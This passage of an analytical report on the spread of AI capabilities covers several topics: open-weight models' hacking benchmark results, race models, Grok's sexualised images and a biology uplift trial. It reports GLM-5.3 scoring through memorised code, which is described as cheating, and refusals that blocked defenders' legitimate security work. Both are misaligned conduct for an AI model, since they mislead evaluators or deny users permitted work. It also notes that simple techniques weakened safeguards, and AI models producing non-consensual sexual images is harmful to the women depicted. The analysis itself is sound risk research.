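AISI warned that its July result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Tests of two more Chinese models soon provided some evidence. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers tests of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on The Last Ones and on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 real flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* gives Z.ai's own score for GLM-5.3, and The Decoder gives the ExploitBench average for the leading American models.

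| Model | Released in 2026 | ExploitBench score | Average step reached in The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June | 24% | 11 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 32% | 17 of 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | August | 54% (Z.ai's figure) | – |
| Leading closed US models | Before Kimi K3 | 76% | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. It was much weaker at exploit development, producing the most serious kind of exploit for none of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models did so for an average of 20.

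Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closer to Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, it produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Chance could easily explain a difference that small. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants tighter control of such models, but it had little to gain from showing that a rival had nearly caught up.

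Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for about two weeks of safety work, so on this test open-weight models took a little under five months to reach the level of Mythos Preview. The best closed models had improved further by then. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by Irregular, an AI security company, while GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports both results and adds that America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leaders.

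Memory accounts for part of these scores. Irregular found that code remembered from training had contributed to about 80 per cent of GLM-5.3's successful searches for flaws that testers had planted in public code, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen closed models do this too. A model that recognises the original code can spot what has changed, but this is little help in finding a flaw that was always there. Memory does not explain all of GLM-5.3's skill, though, because Anthropic's researchers also used it to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and in device software.

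In November *Wired* reported a test by the evaluation company Vals AI on two simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, met 81 per cent of its goals on average and a DeepSeek model met 73 per cent. The gap was wider in the harder network, where the models had to pass through one company to reach another. OpenAI's model met 27 of the 31 goals there and DeepSeek's met 21, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. If the averages give both networks equal weight, DeepSeek's model must have done slightly better in the easier one, meeting about 78 per cent of its goals to the OpenAI model's 75.

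Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model. AISI found a larger difference in July, when a full-length run on its networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Low prices can make up for weaker ability. For $1,000, an attacker could make 11 attempts with a model that costs $85 per attempt, or 840 with one that costs $1.19. If the expensive model succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts and the cheap one in only 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success would be 69 per cent with the expensive model and over 99.9 per cent with the cheap one. This assumes that attempts are independent and that nobody notices the failures. Retrying doesn't help if the model gets stuck at the same step every time, and hundreds of failed break-ins would alert any competent security team.

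### What shortens the lag

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes two effects of more efficient training. Developers with small budgets can afford performance that was once beyond them (the access effect), and developers with large budgets get better models for the same money (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and others reach them later.

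Suppose a leader spends *R* times as much on training as a follower, and the cost of reaching any given level falls by a factor of *g* each year. The follower will match the leader's current model after

log *R* / log *g* years.

If the leader spends ten times as much as the follower and costs fall threefold each year, the follower lags by just over two years. To lag by only six months, the follower would have to spend about 58 per cent as much as the leader. A developer that spends much less and is still only six months behind must have some other help.

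Published research helps later developers by sparing them many failed experiments. They may also be able to improve hacking ability without a new base model. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2 and gave it more post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its ExploitBench score more than doubled in about two months. Since GLM-5.2's weights are public, other developers could start from the same base without paying for pre-training, although they would still need suitable tasks and computing power.

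Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, saves even more work, but it can copy only the skills that appear in those outputs. Closed models refuse many hacking requests, so their outputs contain fewer examples of hacking than of ordinary programming. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind at exploits. Restricting access to a model like Mythos Preview makes it harder to distil and to misuse. This protection is limited, since Z.ai came close to Mythos Preview on Anthropic's test within five months, even though it was barred from Project Glasswing as a Chinese company.

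### The least guarded model

Attackers choose which model to use. Suppose ten models are equally good at hacking, nine of them refuse 99 per cent of malicious requests and the tenth refuses none. The average refusal rate is 89 per cent, but an attacker who knows about the tenth model can use it and meet no refusals. Protection therefore depends on the most capable model available without effective safeguards, and better safeguards on other models cannot make up for their absence on that one.

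In 2026 the safeguards of open-weight and closed models could differ greatly. The safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, refused none of its hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Another organisation, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two other closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but developers of closed models can fix such gaps for every user at once.

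Z.ai took more care with GLM-5.3. It trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, screened risky requests and kept the most sensitive functions on its own service for verified users. But screening stops working once people run the weights on their own computers, and Anthropic found that fairly simple techniques could weaken the model's refusals while leaving most of its ordinary abilities intact.

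The number of developers matters because it takes only one to release a dangerous model. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several well-meaning parties each estimate whether an action would do more good than harm, and any one of them can take it alone. The party with the most optimistic estimate decides for everybody, so a harmful action can go ahead even if nearly all of them correctly judge it harmful.

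If each of *N* developers has an independent chance *p* of releasing the model in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| Developers able to release | Chance of a release if *p* = 2% | Chance of a release if *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% |
| 20 | 33% | 88% |

To keep the total chance at 10 per cent with ten developers, each would have to cut its own chance to about 1 per cent.

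Real developers do not decide independently. If all ten followed the same law or relied on the same safety test, they might all release or all refuse, and the chance of at least one release would stay at 10 per cent. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend moving toward shared decisions by giving weight to what the other parties have decided. Developers may also react to one another. Once a rival has published a model, withholding a similar one protects hardly anybody, and competition for customers is a reason to publish it.

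Differences between developers matter more than the table suggests. If nine of ten developers each had a 2 per cent chance of releasing their weights and the tenth had a 90 per cent chance, the chance of at least one release would be 92 per cent. Using their average of 10.8 per cent in the formula would give only 68 per cent. The situation in 2026 was closer to the unequal case, because several Chinese companies routinely published their weights while Anthropic and OpenAI kept their strongest models closed. Adding another cautious developer would change the total very little, but adding a second one that routinely publishes would keep it high if the first stopped publishing.

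The formula also applies when a release would do good. Z.ai argued that advanced tools should be available to small security teams and the volunteers who maintain free software, not controlled by a few closed companies. If Z.ai is right, having many developers makes it less likely that excessive caution will keep those tools from people who need them.

### What defenders can do first

Finding flaws helps defenders more than attackers, because a defender who finds one can fix it, while an attacker still has to build an exploit. Open-weight models have also caught up faster at finding flaws than at exploiting them. By Z.ai's own unverified figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent at identifying and confirming flaws, compared with 83.8 per cent for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. On exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 per cent.

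Project Glasswing coincided with a surge in repairs. In April, 21 large organisations publicly recorded 142 per cent more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline, and in May they recorded 262 per cent more, according to Epoch AI. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said leading models had done a year's worth of its testing in under three weeks.

The number of flaws found may reflect heavy spending as well as better models. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI thinks older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools.

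A comparison with firms outside the programme also points to a smaller effect. According to a social media post reproduced by Mediafax, a paper compared 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not join. The Glasswing firms disclosed about 36 more flaws a month each than the Chinese firms, on a base of 29. Compared with 26 large firms from other countries, the gain was only about 40 per cent, or roughly 12 flaws a month. Anthropic chose the participants, so they may have differed from other firms from the start.

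The value of this early work depends on how many flaws remain. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, and an attacker with a good model has a 10 per cent chance of finding each one. The attacker then has a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one, which falls to 10 per cent if defenders repair nine beforehand. In a program with 100 such flaws, repairing 90 would lower the attacker's chance only from almost 100 per cent to 65. A few months of early access can therefore protect a carefully maintained program more than a neglected one.

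Defenders should do somewhat better than this if both sides use similar models, because those models will tend to find the same flaws. An attacker who searches the code after defenders do will find the easiest-to-spot flaws already fixed.

Repairs take time, though. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai said its tests had found 2,436 flaws in 269 free software projects. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, 53 of these flaws were public, and the rest were confidential while it notified the projects. Even a finished repair protects only the people who install it, and attackers can learn from a published repair where the flaw was. In Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 built a working exploit from two publicly known flaws for $20.40, with 20 minutes of a person's attention. The lag is therefore useful until users have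 updated their computers, which can be months after a developer finds the flaw.

Restrictions can also hinder defenders. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack after the safeguards of American models blocked its work. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) tests whether models can find and repair flaws, and counts refusals as failures. GPT-6 Sol scored 78 per cent and the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 75, but GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models in the world, scored only 41, presumably because it refused many of the tasks.

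Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this overstates the benefit, because a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change tactics in a week. Both may be right, but about different targets. A large technology company can search its own code with the newest model and update its servers the same day, whereas a hospital depends on suppliers and can't easily switch off its equipment.

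### Attacks on real targets

Simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones in some ways. The Last Ones, for example, has no security staff, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route to the goal that its designers built in. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Many real organisations have small, weakly defended systems.

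Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research firm, says that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and writing malware, according to The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*. TeamT5 could not always tell which model the hackers had used, and the groups may have had other reasons to attack more often.

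These hackers considered more than capability when choosing an open-weight model. TeamT5 says they prefer DeepSeek, which is cheap and has weak safeguards. It had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, which it believes is too expensive for them to run. They also used ChatGPT and Claude Code, so they have had some access to closed models. For experienced hackers who want to save time on ordinary tasks, when an open-weight model becomes cheap and good enough may matter more than when one matches Mythos Preview.

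Attacks with less human direction have been less successful. Palo Alto Networks observed a Chinese criminal using an agent that ran on DeepSeek and chose its own targets. The agent did in minutes what would normally take many hours, but its attempted break-ins failed, according to Punto Informatico's *Agente AI con DeepSeek usato per colpire server vulnerabili*. In June, about two months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a consultant at GuidePoint Security said that much of the AI-written attack software researchers had found in real use was not very good.

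## When wide access leads to harm: sexual deepfakes and a biology trial

The criminal whose DeepSeek agent failed to break into anything did little damage despite having a capable model. Wide access to a tool leads to harm when enough people want to misuse it and succeed when they try. On the social network X, the chatbot Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days at users' request. In a biology laboratory, however, beginners who spent eight weeks with the best chatbots of mid-2025 completed the main tasks no more often than beginners who had only the internet.

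Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the other tools they would have used. One measure is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. If 10 per cent of people succeed with AI and 5 per cent without, the ratio is 2. But the total number of successes also depends on how many people try:

successes = people who try × share who succeed.

If AI doubles the success rate and leads five times as many people to try, successes rise tenfold. An experiment that assigns people to a task can measure the change in the success rate but not in how many people try.

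### Open image models and the trade in likenesses

People used Photoshop to make fake sexual images of others before AI could do it. In 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight models that turn written descriptions into pictures. People who run these models on their own computers can leave out the filters that developers of closed image models apply.

A general model cannot accurately depict most private individuals, so users fine-tune it on photos of the person they want to depict. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing this takes by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. For a layer with 4,000 × 4,000 = 16 million weights, the add-on could be the product of a 4,000 × 16 grid and a 16 × 4,000 grid. Together these hold 128,000 numbers to train, less than 1 per cent of the layer's total.

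*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) measured the sharing of deepfake models. By December 2024, users of the model-sharing site Civitai had uploaded 34,439 models labelled "Celebrity", and people had downloaded them almost 15 million times. One person in that category had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. Of 2,083 deepfake models the researchers labelled by hand, 96 per cent depicted women. Some makers needed as few as 20 photos, and according to online guides, making a model took about 15 minutes on a good home computer.

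These figures measure access more than harm. Someone who downloads a model could make thousands of images with it or none, and the researchers made no images. Only 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" models carried the tag "sexy", and far fewer carried "nude". But Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so makers had a reason to avoid such tags.

A small group uploaded many of the models. Of the 2,804 users who contributed, one uploaded 975 models and about half uploaded just one. Tips on the site totalled only about $1,500, so they can't have been the main motive. On the message board 4chan, some users request images and others make them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of those exchanges, argues that earlier research overlooked a shift towards victims who are not famous, partly because images of them are scattered and spread less widely.

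Deepfake models made up 7 per cent of the Stable Diffusion variants that Hawkins and colleagues examined, but 29 per cent of the variants of Flux, a newer open model that was released in August 2024 and is easier to customise. This fits the staged-risk claim that harm grows faster than use, but the evidence is limited because the shares count models, not the pictures people made with them.

### Grok on X

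Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok and owns X. On 31 December 2025, Musk posted a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users then flooded Grok's account on X with requests to undress people in photos, and the account posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

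The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group, separately estimated how many were sexualised.

| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 9 days | 11 days |
| All images posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men or children |
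| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated number | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

Both teams used AI to classify images, and the Times checked a selection by hand. The CCDH count includes people in underwear or swimwear, and the group did not assess whether they had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. So neither total is a count of illegal images. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated about 23,000 overall. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

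The increase is much more certain than the exact total. Even if every image in the previous nine days had been sexualised, the lower estimate would still be almost six times as high. Conger and colleagues also compare Grok with MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, which held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. By the lower estimate, Grok produced that many sexualised images about every five hours, although a picture of someone in a bikini is not equivalent to a pornographic video.

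| Step | Cost to the user | Skill needed | How the image reaches an audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing software | Time to alter each photo | Photo editing | The maker posts it |
| Open image models, from 2022 | A powerful home computer | Installing a model and fine-tuning it on one person | The maker posts it |
| Ready-made models on Civitai | The same computer, but no fine-tuning | Downloading a file and describing a picture | The maker posts it |
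| Grok on X, December 2025 | Nothing, until 8 January | Writing a short request about a photo | Grok's account posts it on X |

Open models had already made these images easy to produce for anyone with some technical skill. Grok removed the need for that skill and gave the images an audience. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, said earlier tools never had "the distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform".

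Many more people tried Grok's image editing because they had seen others use it. Grok could already edit images before Musk's post, so a sudden gain in ability does not explain the surge. The slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor expect in hospitals offers little protection here, because people don't have to reorganise their work to type a request.

### What X and the regulators did

X restricted image-making on Grok's account to paying users on 8 January, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January it stopped the account from putting real people in revealing clothes. The separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The article also put the average over the 11 days at 190 sexualised images a minute. At that rate, each day of delay added about 270,000 images.

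Regulators acted quickly at first. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The week the investigation opened, the British government also brought into force a law against creating sexual deepfakes and said it would outlaw supplying tools designed to make them, according to Liberal.gr's *Συνεχίζεται η «επίθεση» κατά του Grok στη Βρετανία*.

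Decisions have taken much longer. In October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had finished gathering evidence but had not said whether X broke the law. Gaps in how the Online Safety Act covers chatbots prevented it from investigating how people made images in the standalone Grok service. But Ofcom persuaded the company, now called SpaceXAI, to restrict sexual content in that service for British users. Reuters had found that Grok still made sexualised images when users said the subject had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

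The European Commission had not decided its own case against X by early December. European law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. She also cites internal documents that reportedly show Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users.

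A European ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that Europeans could still reach nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites a day later. One day is too short to judge the ban, but closing some of these sites will achieve little if their users can move to the others.

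### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Chatbots score well on written biology tests, which has raised fears that they could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether that knowledge helps people do hands-on laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

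The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Before the assignment, everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen dangerous requests. Participants worked alone, without instructions, and chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Assessors judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

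The trial's five tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
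| Completed the cell-growing task, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main measure, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. If one more person in the AI group had succeeded, the two groups' rates would have been almost equal.

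The trial had so little power because the tasks were much harder than expected. Its designers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent. The researchers calculate that, at the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise from 6.6 to about 12 per cent) and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

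Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5 per cent. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had registered in advance.

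Participants with AI also made more partial progress. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The one step where they weren't ahead was completing the DNA task, where the models often gave wrong answers.

Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it helped them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video can show careful laboratory work. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, which suggests that more access alone would not have helped.

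The trial made the work easier for beginners than it would be in practice, because they were given an equipped laboratory and the materials and never had to link the tasks into one complete project. But it may also understate the danger, since a determined person could take longer than eight weeks, learn to use the models better or work with others. Participants used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, and it cannot show what the much stronger models of late 2026 would do.

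### What turns access into harm

People wanted sexual deepfakes before there were tools to make them, and each easier tool reached more of those people. The trial can't measure demand for biological weapons, because its volunteers were paid to do harmless work. Presumably very few people want to make such a weapon, but even modest uplift matters when one success could be catastrophic. If 1,000 people try and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI, the expected number of successes is 0.1. If AI multiplies each person's chance by 1.42, that number rises to 0.14, and if it multiplies it by 2.62, to 0.26. Demand therefore helps to predict how often people will misuse a tool, but is a poor guide to how much damage they could do.

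The two cases differ most clearly in what users still had to do themselves. A Grok user needed only a photo and a sentence, and the software did the rest. The biology participants had to turn advice into skilled movements, repeatedly and over several days. The trial supplied the materials, so skill was the only bottleneck it tested. An attacker would also have to obtain equipment and supplies. An experienced biologist already has much of the skill, so these results provide little evidence about how much AI would help one.

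It also matters whether users can tell when they have succeeded. Anyone can see whether a picture looks convincing and try again if it doesn't, and hackers can run an exploit to see if it works. In the biology trial, few participants finished even though they could have the DNA from their experiments tested and get the results within a day. A beginner can't tell from a failed test which step went wrong, and Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognise a chatbot's wrong answers.

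In both cases most of the harm falls on other people, so this factor can't explain why the outcomes differed, but it does help explain why the harm on X continued for days. The women in the pictures were harmed, while X's head of product reported the highest engagement in the company's history during the same period, without mentioning the images. A large fine would make X pay for some of the harm, but no regulator had imposed one over Grok's images by early December.

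Intermediaries can block misuse when it has to pass through them. X sharply reduced the number of images on Grok's account with one change to its settings, and could have done so earlier. Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, according to an NBC News report cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the tools behind these images.

Rules at the sites that host models seem to matter too. Hugging Face prohibited content about people who had not consented, while Civitai's rules at the time left a loophole for models whose sample pictures were not explicit. Deepfake models made up about 4 per cent of the models Hawkins and colleagues examined on Hugging Face and 18 per cent of those on Civitai. Part of that gap may exist because on Civitai the researchers looked only at LoRA models, the kind most deepfake makers use. Sites also cannot stop people from using models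 already on their own computers.

In biology, suppliers of materials and equipment can refuse a suspicious order even if an open-weight model has answered every question. That protection would remain if AI gave better advice, but the need for laboratory skill might not. Hong and colleagues point to AI tools that could automate laboratory work. If beginners could send instructions to a machine, they would no longer need much of the manual skill that the trial's participants lacked, and whoever ran the machine would have to decide which instructions to accept.

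## Whether more developers make a race more dangerous

Under the unilateralist's curse, ten developers are riskier than one simply because there are more of them. In a development race, where finishing first brings an advantage and safety work slows developers down, each developer may also become less careful because it has rivals. In formal models of such races, an extra developer usually raises the danger, but the result depends on what developers know about one another and on whether each newcomer brings its own resources and dangers.

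### Capability, safety and enmity

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability *c* at random between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

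Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is large, a weak team can rarely catch up by skipping them.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with about that probability, so overtaking is worth *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore holds back as long as

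*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses as much safety as it can have without being overtaken, which is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

For example, suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8, the second team has 0.5, and *e* = 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.5 to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.4.

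Now a third team joins with a capability of 0.7. The lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster doubles to 80 per cent. A newcomer with a capability of 0.4 would have changed nothing. One with 1.2 would have led by 0.4 and made the race safer by raising the leader's safety level to 0.8. On average, though, newcomers narrow the lead. With *n* teams, the expected gap between the top two is μ/(*n* + 1), or a third of μ with two teams and a sixth with five.

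Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability and teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. The values in the table come from their formulas with *e* = 0.5.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 4, two teams | μ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
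| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

A team that knows nothing has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Its carelessness can cause a disaster only if it wins, so it has less reason to be careful when it has more rivals. A little extra speed improves its chances by the same amount however many rivals it has. The best safety level is therefore μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, and falls as teams join.

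When teams know only their own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger. Strong teams expect to win anyway, so only weak ones take risks. A weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes less likely with each team that joins. In this example, five teams are safer than two once μ exceeds about 3.8, but at that point the risk is only about 5 per cent in either case. When μ is lower, even fairly strong teams cut their precautions, and extra teams increase the danger.

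Information can make a race more dangerous because a leader may learn that a rival is close behind. Teams that know nothing can't respond to a narrow lead, so the top row of the table is the safest. Public benchmarks put today's developers nearer to the bottom row, although each also has unreleased models that its rivals can't test.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and reducing the enmity between them, for instance through joint projects. With a lead of 0.3, lowering enmity (*e*) from 0.5 to 0.3 would make the leader completely safe. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to firms that promise to give away part of any enormous profit. Such a promise makes winning less valuable compared with losing, so it should work much like lower enmity.

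### Racing for a prize of negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources, such as chips and researchers, between speed and safety. The paper finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

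They also find a critical market size below which a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Firms in larger markets race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Suppose five firms are racing to build AGI with equal chances of winning, and whichever wins has a 60 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The winner gains 100 if it avoids a catastrophe, and every firm loses 100 if it doesn't. Even for the winner, building AGI has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20.

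A firm that stays out of the race still suffers if another firm causes the catastrophe, so its expected loss is 60. If it races, it faces the same loss but has a one-in-five chance of a prize whose expected value is 40. That chance is worth 8, which reduces its expected loss to 52. All five firms therefore race, although each would be better off if none did. The example assumes that one firm's withdrawal wouldn't make the others any safer.

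The firms would still race if the catastrophe were worse. If every firm lost 1,000 in it instead of 100, the expected loss would be 592 from racing and 600 from staying out, so racing would still be better by 8. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about when firms deploy AGI. Because the catastrophe lowers every firm's payoff, its size cancels out of the decision.

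Competitive pressure may explain why some executives warn about AI while building it as fast as they can. In an article from the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda says firms race "because other firms are racing". Bueno de Mesquita adds that a firm may sincerely want regulation, since a rule binding all firms would relieve it of the pressure to sacrifice safety.

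Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of the resources on safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous when the number of firms exceeds the critical market size. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry of two or three firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

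The researchers do, however, see a case for one kind of newcomer, a public project that puts safety ahead of speed. Suppose four private firms together have a 60 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A public project enters with a 20 per cent chance of winning and, if it wins, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the private firms behave as before, the overall risk falls to 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50 per cent. The project would increase the overall risk only if it made the private firms so much more reckless that their own risk rose above 72.5 per cent.

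In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to a slower and safer approach gives its competitors a reason to slow down too, and a cautious public project has a similar effect. They find that such policies help only in some circumstances. A public project would also have to stay cautious once it had a chance of winning, and a government that saw AI as a contest with another country might not allow that.

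### How much delay a laboratory will accept

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the effect of each extra laboratory. The model covers the same period of AI progress as Gan's work on pauses. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time, so an extra month of delay usually lowers the total hazard. A laboratory accepts that month only if the hazard falls by at least

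*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)Π/(Π + *NB*).

Gan calls this the hurdle. Its terms are:

- *N* is the number of laboratories.
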